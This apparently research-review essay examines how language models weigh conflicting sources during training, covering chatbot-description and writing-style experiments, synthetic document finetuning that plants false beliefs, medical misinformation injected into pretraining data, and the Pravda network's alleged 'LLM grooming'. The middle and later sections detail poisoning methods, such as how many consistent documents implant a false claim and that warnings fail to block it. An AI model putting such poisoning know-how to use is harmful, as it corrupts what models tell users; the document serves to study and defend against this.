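Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used sources that look more like real ones. They wanted to know whether a model could learn accurate facts about AI systems, including itself, from training data that also contain mistaken or dishonest claims. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot's behavior. One might report that a chatbot answers in German, and the other that it replies with antonyms.

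For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included what Berglund and colleagues call demonstrations, which in this experiment were further descriptions with no outlet named. Each one matched either TechNews or BusinessNews, and an outlet's reliability was the proportion of demonstrations that matched it. If TechNews was 75% reliable, about 30 of the 40 chatbots had demonstrations that agreed with it and about 10 had demonstrations that agreed with BusinessNews. The researchers finetuned the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 and asked it what the other 20 chatbots do. It had seen only the two conflicting reports about these.

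| Demonstrations matching TechNews | Answers matching TechNews | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 60% | 7 points |

If the model matched the frequency of claims in the two reports about each test chatbot, every row would show 50%. Instead, it followed the outlet with the better record, even when that outlet had been wrong on a quarter of the chatbots. The 60% in the last row may be chance, since there were only 20 test chatbots, or the model may have treated TechNews as a better authority on chatbots because of its name.

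In the third row, the model agreed with TechNews more often than the demonstrations had. This could happen even if the model judged the outlet's reliability correctly, because a model that assigns TechNews's description a 75% probability and always picks its most probable answer would agree with TechNews every time.

This experiment comes close to truthful-source inference on a small scale. GPT-3 had to work out which outlet tended to be right and apply that to chatbots for which it had no other evidence. But "right" here means only that the outlet agreed with the descriptions that had no outlet attached. GPT-3 may have learned only that text without an outlet usually repeats TechNews, and continued the test prompt accordingly.

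The test was also less demanding than the one by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. GPT-3 had to recall a description, whereas Pythia had to use a definition to answer questions about someone's occupation or nationality. Berglund and colleagues tried a harder version in which the model had to behave like the chatbot as the more reliable outlet described it, but the early results were inconclusive. Their evidence is therefore more about what a model asserts than what it has internalised.

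### How far this carries over to pretraining

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains both sets of experiments as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. On this account, the model infers that one source is reliable because that would explain the other training data, and then applies this hypothesis to new claims. This describes the behaviour well, particularly for the two outlets, but neither experiment establishes that the model represents such a hypothesis. Gradient alignment could produce the same behaviour in the tag experiments without one. The failed probe also gives some reason to doubt the explanation, at least if it means that the model consults a source's record while answering.

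The experiments show that source weighting can arise from ordinary next-token training, without instructions to prefer one source or labels marking claims as true. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because in stage one and in the demonstrations, a set of consistent documents made it clear which source was right.

Pretraining data have no such answer key, so a model would have to work out which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time, using each to infer the other. Computer scientists call this problem truth discovery. The algorithms in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) give a source a higher reliability score if it often provides trustworthy information, and favour a claim if sources with high scores support it. Unlike a majority vote, they can therefore choose a claim that only a minority of sources make. But they are designed for this purpose, and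 the tag experiments don't show that next-token training alone would produce anything similar.

The difference in reliability between the sources was also extreme. In both studies, if one source was right 90% of the time, the other was right only 10%. A forum is rarely that unreliable, so a model has good reason to learn from it, though somewhat less than from an encyclopedia. Neither study tested two sources that were both usually right but to different degrees, as with the bridge.

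Even the most relevant experiments here don't measure how much repetition it takes to outweigh a source's reliability. The two outlets each described every chatbot, so neither had an advantage in numbers. In stage two of the tag experiments, each alias had a single definition with no rival. A preference that breaks a tie between two reports may be far too weak for three encyclopedia entries to outweigh ten forum posts.

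No published study appears to vary both claim frequency and source reliability in training. Krestnikov's data contain no sources, and Schuster and colleagues varied the two together only in the prompt. Nobody seems to have repeated the tag experiments on a model larger than Llama 2 7B. GPT-3 is much larger, but it was given only the recall test. Evidence from more natural documents is less encouraging. When Slocum and colleagues changed how credible the people and institutions in their finetuning documents appeared, the change had no strong effect.

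To run the missing experiment, a researcher could take the model after stage one and give each new alias one definition with the reliable tag and several rival definitions with the unreliable tag, then add rivals until the model's answer changed. Repeating this at different levels of reliability would show how many documents from an unreliable source it takes to outweigh one from a reliable source. To resemble the bridge, both sources should be right more often than not, and the final question should name neither.

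The researcher would also have to decide what counts as repetition. When Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, its accuracy at acting on the descriptions was at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. Ten differently worded forum posts that give 1931 may therefore affect a model more than ten exact copies of one post, although the claim frequency is ten in both cases.

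## Writing style and agreement with the majority as cues

The random tags in the finetuning experiments carried no information about reliability until training gave them a track record. Real documents contain cues that a model has seen throughout pretraining, such as the tone of a newspaper report or the misspellings in a hurried post. If these cues affect how much a model learns from a text, it should favour one of two conflicting texts even when the finetuning data give no reason to trust one over the other. Li and colleagues tested this with contradictory biographies of invented people.

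### Two versions of the same life

Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then made a second version of each person with five different details. To compare newspapers with novels, they presented one version in five newspaper-style texts and the other in five novel-style texts, using templates written with the help of GPT-4. In their examples, Olivia Hamilton is born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper-style text and in Paris in 1803 in the novel-style text, which opens with "Once upon a time".

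They finetuned Llama 2 7B on all the texts, then compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of short, plain statements, such as one that puts Hamilton's birth in Nanjing and another that puts it in Paris. The preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the claim from texts in the first style. Both claims appear equally often in the training data, so a model that only matched frequencies should score about 50%.

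| Comparison | All five details | Birth date only | Employer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
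| Social media over novels | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

The model favoured formal styles over informal ones and correct spelling over misspelling, but had no overall preference between two formal styles or two informal ones. When Li and colleagues mixed ten styles, each with its own version of the facts about every person, the model again favoured formal styles such as textbooks, newspapers and Wikipedia. It also learned faster from newspaper and scientific texts when it trained on one style at a time, with no conflicting claims.

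Much of the effect comes from birth dates. Without them, the five clear preferences in the table shrink to between 55% and 60%. The data have 67,200 possible birth dates but only 100 possible values for each of the other details. Dates may therefore be harder to learn, which would give the style more chance to make a difference.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern changed when Li and colleagues reworded the test statements in the style of a novel. The score for newspapers over novels fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for majors, but the average hardly changed, at 64.8%. A model that only matched the style of the prompt to the style of a source should have favoured the novel's version of these statements, so the preference for newspapers looks more like source weighting. However, a single flowery sentence is a fairly weak style cue,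 and a longer passage in the style of a novel might have had more influence.

The preference score, like pair accuracy in Krestnikov's experiments, counts wins and doesn't measure probabilities, so 63.9% doesn't mean that a newspaper text counted for almost twice as much as a novel-style one. Li and colleagues also kept the number of texts equal in these comparisons, so the comparisons don't show how many forum posts would outweigh an encyclopedia entry.

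### Differences between models

The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family. It also appeared in two Chinese models, which Li and colleagues finetuned on translated texts.

| Model | Newspapers over social media | Good over poor spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.7% | 59.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 77.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Baichuan 7B | 60.1% | 58.8% |

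Li and colleagues suggest that the models differ because their pretraining data and methods differ. Pythia had by far the strongest preference for newspapers and the weakest for good spelling, so the two preferences probably don't come from a single sensitivity to signs of careful writing. A model may instead learn each cue separately, depending on what the cue appeared with in its training data.

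### Learning which features go with agreement

Li and colleagues explain these preferences by proposing that a text's style indicates how well it is likely to agree with other documents. On this account, models favor newspaper prose because what newspapers print usually matches other documents, while novels are full of people and events that appear nowhere else.

The researchers first tested the idea with invented newspapers, so the model had no earlier associations with them. Each biography began by naming a newspaper from one of two groups, A or B. The researchers split the people into an evidence set and a test set. Each person in the evidence set had one text from each group, with conflicting details, plus further texts in a neutral style that repeated one version or the other. At a ratio of 9:1, nine neutral texts supported A's version for every one that supported B's. People in the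 test set had only the two conflicting texts, so any preference between them had to come from what the model had learned about the newspapers from other people's biographies.

When the neutral texts were evenly split, the model favoured A's version in about half the pairs. As the ratio moved towards 9:1, its preference for A increased for all five details. At 9:1, the preference grew gradually until about the tenth pass through the data, then levelled off.

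In a harder variant, every text cited the same invented publication, "Global News", and only the volume number differed. Numbers below 1,000 marked group A and those above 1,000 marked group B. The model learned this distinction too, so the cue doesn't have to be a fixed word or name.

These experiments resemble the ones with random tags and invented news outlets, but here each person in the evidence set has neutral texts on both sides. A's version would be in the majority for every person at 6:4, just as it is at 9:1, so a model that only tracked which newspaper sided with the majority should prefer A equally in both cases. Instead, the preference for A grew with the size of the majority.

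The size of the majority also determines how much the model's predictions improve. At 9:1, as with the encyclopedia and the local histories, knowing which version A printed saves about half a bit per neutral text, compared with only 0.03 bits at 6:4.

The position of the cue also seems to matter. When the newspaper's name came first, the model's internal activity for texts from the same group became similar, but when the name came last, the two groups were not distinguishable in the same analysis. This fits the weak effect of tags at the end of a definition.

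### Erasing and reversing the preference for newspapers

Li and colleagues then used the same method on real styles, replacing the invented sources with newspapers and novels. Without neutral texts, the model strongly favoured the newspaper version. When neutral texts supported both versions equally, the preference nearly disappeared. When they supported the novel version by 9:1, the model favoured that version instead.

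This is good evidence that agreement with other texts can change a style preference, but weaker evidence that agreement created the preference in pretraining. Most biographical facts on the web probably appear in fairly formal prose, so a model may have seen more examples linking a name to a birthplace in that style. It would then learn faster from newspaper texts because their style is familiar, whether or not newspapers agree with other documents. Finetuning could also override a preference that arose this way.

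Balanced evidence was enough to erase the preference, which is also surprising. Someone who had learned from years of reading that newspapers are more dependable than novels would not give up that view after a set of cases in which the two were equally accurate. The preference from pretraining may therefore be shallow, or finetuning on a small, uniform set of texts may have an unusually strong effect.

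To settle the matter, researchers would have to change how often documents in each style agree with other documents during pretraining, then measure the resulting preference. The cost kept Li and colleagues from doing this. They also did not measure whether newspapers in real training data agree with other documents more often than novels or social media posts do, although the hypothesis depends on it.

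### Frequency one level up

If the hypothesis is right, source weighting is not a fully separate alternative to claim frequency, because it also depends on how often claims appear. The model gives a source more weight because the source's claims on other questions match those of many other documents.

This still differs from frequency matching. If an encyclopedia agrees with most documents about rivers, capitals and chemistry, a model could give it enough weight to assert its claim about the bridge, even though most documents contradict that claim.

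Whether agreement is a good guide to reliability depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the majority is right with probability m and that a source is right with probability r. If their errors are independent, the source agrees with the majority with probability

rm + (1 − r)(1 − m)

because the two agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Each extra percentage point of reliability changes the agreement by 2m − 1 points. More reliable sources therefore agree with the majority more often if it is right more than half the time, and less often if it is wrong more than half the time.

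| Source | Agreement if the majority is right 90% of the time | Agreement if the majority is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 95% of the time | 86% | 41% |
| Independent, right 60% of the time | 58% | 48% |
| Copies the majority | 100% | 100% |

The first column is probably more realistic for most ordinary facts, and there agreement with the majority ranks the two independent sources correctly. But the copier has the highest agreement in both columns. In the first, it always agrees with the majority, even though it is right 90% of the time, less often than the better independent source.

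A model that ranked sources by agreement with the majority would rank a source lowest if it was right where the majority was wrong. A website that published only corrections of popular mistakes about bridges, for example, could be right every time and still rank below the forum, because it would disagree with most other documents on every question it covered. The website might avoid this if it were written like a newspaper, because the preferences that Li and colleagues found are for styles, so a preference learned from other newspapers would extend to it. It would lose this advantage if the model learned to recognise the site itself, for example from its name.

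Sources can also agree without repeating each other. The toll accounts that begin in 1934 support the encyclopedias' date without stating it, and Krestnikov's chained-verification test suggests that even small models can be sensitive to such indirect evidence. The neutral texts in Li and colleagues' experiments only restated one version or the other, so they tested whether a source gains weight from repetition. Nobody appears to have tested whether a source gains weight when its claims fit with different kinds of evidence.

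### How people judge sources they can't check

People often rely on agreement too. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses a novice who has to choose between two experts and knows too little to assess their claims directly. The novice can find out what other experts think. Similarly, from 1923 to 1993, American courts tested scientific testimony by whether the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. If agreement is a reasonable guide for novices and courts, it seems reasonable for a language model to use it too, since the model can't check claims by observation.

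But Goldman doesn't think the novice should simply count experts. Let H be the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, and let X and Y be two posters who both assert it. By Bayes' rule, their two posts multiply the odds of H by

[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false)]

If Y repeats whatever X writes, the second factor is 1, as with the posters who copied one leaflet. It is also 1 if Y repeats only 40% of X's claims, provided Y is equally likely to repeat true and false ones. Y's post counts as further evidence only if Y might have noticed a mistake that X missed. Goldman therefore holds that creationists would not deserve more trust than evolutionary scientists even if creationists were more numerous, partly because they depend more on their opinion leaders.

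Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of people who hold an opinion is often a bad idea, but disputes the principle that opinions which aren't independent add no evidence. Coady thinks the formal argument for this principle rests on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can carry some information when people are careful about whom they copy. If forum users tend to repeat leaflets that cite records and ignore those that don't, ten copies of a leaflet are at least weak evidence that it was a good one. The second factor in Goldman's formula is then above 1.

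Either way, the comparison with people only partly justifies the model's behavior. Li and colleagues generated all the neutral texts in their experiments from the same invented details, so nine texts supporting one version were one claim in nine wordings. They still raised the model's trust in the newspaper that agreed with them. Nothing in the texts revealed the copying, so a careful human reader might have made the same mistake. Real data would often contain clues to copying, but it is unclear whether models learn to use them during training.

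People can also ask how a source came to know something. *Does the Majority Always Know Best?* (Einav, 2014) describes an experiment in which three puppets looked at a hidden drawing and called it, for example, a ball, while a fourth called it an orange. When someone else had made the drawing, six-year-olds sided with the majority in 3.5 of 4 trials on average. When the fourth puppet had made it, they did so in only 0.6 of 4. Five-year-olds showed the same pattern less strongly. The children had no record of past agreement to go on, and apparently reasoned that whoever draws a picture knows what it shows.

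A model could in principle learn something similar, since its training data include many accounts of who was present at an event and who only heard about it. It might then learn more from an engineer's diary of the bridge's opening than from a later guidebook. Li and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because neither the styles nor the invented newspapers indicated how a writer knew the details.

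### Style in newer training data

Formal text isn't always the most useful training data. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained separate 1.71-billion-parameter models on different kinds of web text, using up to 100 billion tokens for each. The model trained on news was one of the weaker ones, in the same group as the one trained on discussion forums, while the model trained on opinion pieces such as reviews and blogs was fourth best. The tests mostly covered common sense, science and general knowledge, and none compared conflicting sources. Still, the result makes it less likely that models favour newspapers simply because news is generally good training material.

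Style can also affect a model's answers before training starts, because many developers use a small classifier to score web pages for quality and discard those with low scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information the same. Average scores from three widely used classifiers, which rate educational value from 0 to 5, rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. At a common cut-off of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, would have passed only after the rewrite. Some rewrites probably changed the content slightly, so these figures are approximate.

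Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, reached a similar conclusion about classifiers trained to distinguish a small trusted collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. They reasoned that if a filter selects better data, a model trained on its selection should also predict lower-quality text better than a model trained on that text directly. This held for mixtures of clean and dirty documents they built themselves, but not for the pages the classifiers selected. They concluded that the "quality" these filters capture is closely related to similarity of style or subject.

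A filter of this kind can turn a source cue into a difference in claim frequency. If it discarded eight of the ten forum posts about the bridge and kept all three encyclopedia entries, 1934, the correct year, would have a majority of three to two. Frequency matching would then give 1934 a probability of 60%, even though the model gave no source extra weight.

Other developers rewrite web pages instead of discarding them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) lists paraphrasing into Wikipedia's formal English as an established method. A forum post rewritten this way would still give 1931, but in encyclopedic prose. If enough training data were rewritten, formal style would be less predictive of agreement with the majority, and if Li and colleagues' hypothesis is right, models should rely on it less. The models in their experiments date from 2023, so current ones may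 have weaker style preferences.

A preference in training also needn't carry over to the prompt. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave chat models, including one from the Llama 2 family, pairs of web texts that disagreed on a contested question. Changes such as adding references or making the tone more neutral generally had little effect or made a text less convincing, but opening with a sentence stating that the text was about the question made it much more convincing. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) found that the most misleading style depended on the type of question. False texts in the style of Wikipedia misled models most on simple factual questions, while those written as news reports or in confident language misled them most on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

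The effect of style in training is hard to isolate because rewriting a text tends to change more than its tone. When Slocum and colleagues replaced technical language with everyday language in documents supporting a false claim, their model accepted the claim somewhat less on some tests. The drop was clearest on a test that used highly technical language, and the rewritten documents had often become more generic too. Making the documents consistent with one another and stating the claim directly in them had a much larger effect than making them look realistic.

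## False documents injected into training data

Li and colleagues used equal numbers of texts for the two versions of each biography. In injection experiments, by contrast, researchers add hundreds or thousands of documents that all support the same false claim, then test whether the model repeats it. These experiments can show how many documents are needed for the model to repeat the claim, and whether it matters which people and institutions the documents name.

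### Planting a claim in a finished model

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a finished model on generated documents that all support a chosen claim. They began with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and likely consequences. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and planned, wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because models trained on the false documents alone tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They finetuned the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time.

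The 24 claims fell into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports in the training data |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
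| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

To see how widely the model applied a false claim, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F), the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Answers mostly fitted the false claim, though less often when the claim was egregious. The model also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though all the documents were in English.

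Models also continued to assert most of the claims when challenged directly. Telling a model in the prompt that its recent finetuning had included something false, and that it should answer from first principles, lowered acceptance only slightly. Most claims also persisted after a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Extra reasoning made little difference, as Qwen3-32B switched positions partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. The egregious claims were easier to dislodge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Sutradhar and Roger found that even a model they had trained to accept facts in its prompt abandoned them under such pressure more easily than models finetuned on documents.

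Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with ordinary truth probes, which classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to tell planted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the false claims, but none of those about events after the training data ended and only two of the five about earlier events. The detections are hard to interpret because the generated documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have responded to that difference.

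### Famous institutions, invented ones or none

The generated documents often attribute their claims to invented experts and organisations. Slocum and colleagues knew from the tag experiments that a model learned more from the source with the better record. They wanted to see whether a model would also learn a planted claim more firmly if its source were more credible. They had a language model rewrite the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible.

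| Change to the documents | Effect on acceptance of the claim |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions replace the invented ones | None |
| Other believable but invented ones replace them | None |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | None |
| Everyday language replaces technical language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

Of the technical tests, everyday language had the clearest effect on Context Comparison, in which the model reads two full descriptions of the world, one with the false claim and one without it, and chooses the more likely one. A model trained on technical documents may have chosen the false description simply because it was more familiar, so the drop on this test is only weak support for the preference for formal prose that Li and colleagues found.

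Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts of the document. Both warnings reduced acceptance of egregious claims but had little or no effect on other claims. When the researchers showed the model one of these documents in a prompt and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily detected the warning and identified the document as false. This ability to recognise an unreliable source hardly affected what the model learned from the same source in training.

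The same gap appears when the documents carry no warning. When asked, the original Llama model rated most of the generated documents as highly artificial, but it still accepted their claims after training on them. Finetuning a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique did not help.

Uptake stopped completely when the researchers replaced the documents with chats whose opening instructions said that the facts were false and that the model had to pretend they were true. When tested without those instructions, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The model may also have had less to store in its weights because it could predict the chats from the false facts in the instructions, but this can't fully explain the result, since the longer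 warning also summarised the false claims and had little effect. Either way, a model apparently has to treat a text as a performance to avoid internalising it, and a statement that the text is false is not enough.

### Number, variety and plausibility

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models usually began to give the false answer between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (one to five million tokens). At 10,000 documents, acceptance of the more plausible claims was already high on direct questions. More documents continued to increase acceptance of egregious claims and improve results on Context Comparison.

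When the researchers used fewer documents but repeated them more often to keep the amount of training constant, the model accepted the more plausible claims just as readily. But for one egregious claim, acceptance on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000 documents shown twenty times each. Berglund and colleagues had found that after training on 300 copies of a single text, GPT-3 could act on almost none of its content, so repetition seems to work only when the documents vary somewhat.

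Variety in the documents mattered most when the model had to apply a claim. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of prompts used to generate the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. At the lowest setting, all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of the same description. Models trained on these answered direct questions about the claim as well as the others did, but did much worse on tasks like the smart oven. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found a similar gap between answering and acting in eight models trained on false content at a dose of 1,000. The models chose the planted answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the corresponding choice 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models with matching truthful training.

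Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document quality by starting with poor documents that contradicted the description of the false world, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then corrected one kind of fault at a time and found that consistency and directness matter much more than realism. Consistency here means that the false documents agree with each other, as with a coherent false rule, not that they agree with the rest of the training data.

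The model more readily accepted false claims that were plausible given the rest of its training data. Before finetuning, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted acceptance after finetuning with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor. A claim could have had a low prior probability because many pretraining documents contradicted it directly or because it conflicted with everything else the model had learned, so this result does not separate claim frequency from consistency.

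Across several model families with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, acceptance of the false claims stayed level or rose with model size. If a better grasp of the world helped a model discount false documents during training, acceptance should have fallen.

### Why the tags mattered and the institutions did not

In the tag experiments, question-answer pairs showed that one tag was unreliable, so a model could predict the answers better by discounting that tag. In Slocum and colleagues' data, no institution had a record of being wrong, and every document supported the same claim whichever institution it named, so the model could ignore the names without making worse predictions.

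With so many documents on one side, a moderate difference in weight would also be hard to detect. If naming a famous university made each document count as one and a half, the 40,000 documents would have the effect of 60,000, but 10,000 were already enough for most of the plausible claims. Li and colleagues could detect weak preferences because they paired each text with a competing one and measured which one the model favored. A better test of the institutions' effect would use perhaps 5,000 documents, where acceptance is still incomplete, or add competing documents that attribute the true claim to someone else.

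This can't explain everything, because the results for egregious claims and on Context Comparison could still have risen, and famous names didn't raise them. The model had also already been pretrained, and must have seen well-known institutions named many times. If pretraining had taught it to learn more from texts that cite them, the famous names should have done better than the invented ones. The result therefore counts against source weighting by name, at least for names in the body of a text. A name at the top might work better, as the tags did, but the warnings were also at the top and had no effect for most claims.

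Finetuning on a large, uniform set of documents may suppress preferences that would matter in pretraining, as balanced evidence suppressed the preference for newspapers in Li and colleagues' experiments. To test this, researchers would have to inject the documents during pretraining.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University replaced part of the Pile with false medical text and trained models on the altered versions. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics. In the first experiments, false articles written by GPT-3.5 replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. The resulting models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics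 and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

When the researchers then reduced misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot does not give the error rate of a model trained on the original Pile, so that figure is hard to assess. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes a comparison from the study, in which replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, in the form of 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

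The 0.001% figure is a share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. Frequency matching depends on the false articles' share of the documents that address the same point. The Pile has about 233,000 references per topic on average, so 2,000 false articles would probably be a small minority of the material on vaccines, though a much larger share than 0.001%. The small rise in harmful answers is roughly what frequency matching predicts from a small minority of false articles. But a reference to a vaccine doesn't necessarily contradict a false claim about it, so on some points few documents may have contradicted the false articles.

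The researchers also estimated that the same attack on Llama 2 70B, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is twenty times as many false articles for a corpus twenty times as large, so their share stays at 0.001%. Scaling the number this way is reasonable if frequency matching holds, because the larger corpus should also contain about twenty times as many accurate documents about vaccines.

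The altered models scored about as well as the control models on five medical benchmarks, so these standard tests did not reveal the damage. Neither further finetuning nor better prompts removed the problem. Medical benchmarks mostly consist of exam questions, which test whether a model can pick out the right answer. A model could still do that while writing false statements more often in open text, just as the frequency-matching model for the bridge gives some probability to both years. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from such results that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety. The team's remedy compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, reports that this method caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

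Alber and colleagues varied the amount of false text in their experiments, but the reports of the experiments include no comparison between credible and less credible sources. The experiments are evidence that a small amount of false text can affect a model during pretraining, and that accurate documents on the same subject do not cancel out its effect.

### Propaganda sites and chatbots

Outside the laboratory, the best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites do little reporting of their own and mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". infoDOCKET (2025) quotes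 its reasoning that the more pro-Russian material there is, the more likely a language model is to absorb it.

The following month, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of answers, rejected them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and presents the audit as proof that the strategy worked.

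Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's findings. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, run from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

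All 34 citations came in response to narrow prompts, such as ones about specific biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and none in response to prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have affected both kinds of prompt. They attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds little except propaganda. They call their study preliminary and acknowledge that a campaign could target such voids deliberately, though the Pravda sites seem to republish pro-Kremlin material of every kind.

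The two sides may agree more than they appear to, because Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, also blames gaps in coverage. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, he says unreliable sites are often the only news that models can reach.

Later audits support the idea that results depend largely on the choice of questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions from known data voids, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used recent claims from Russia, China and Iran.

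| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 claims from the Pravda network | 34% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, some broad and some narrow | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 30 questions about 15 recent claims | About 75% debunked the claim |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated the claim |

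The definitions also differ, since GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer went on to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. A model can also treat the same claim differently from one attempt to the next. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes found no evidence, sometimes attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and sometimes stated it as fact.

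### Why search hides the effect of training

All these chatbots can search the web, and the pages they find become part of the prompt. A false answer may therefore come from a retrieved page rather than from the model's weights. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Their audit can't show whether the 3.6 million articles also affected any model's training.

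NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the proportion of chatbot answers repeating false claims rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while the proportion of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to the spread of live web search. The rise from 18% to 35% alone could be misread as a sign that the training data had become more polluted. By January 2026, the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

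The timing of the claims makes a training effect even less likely. The claims in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and researchers questioned the chatbots in mid-July, so most of the claims were probably too recent to be in the models' training data.

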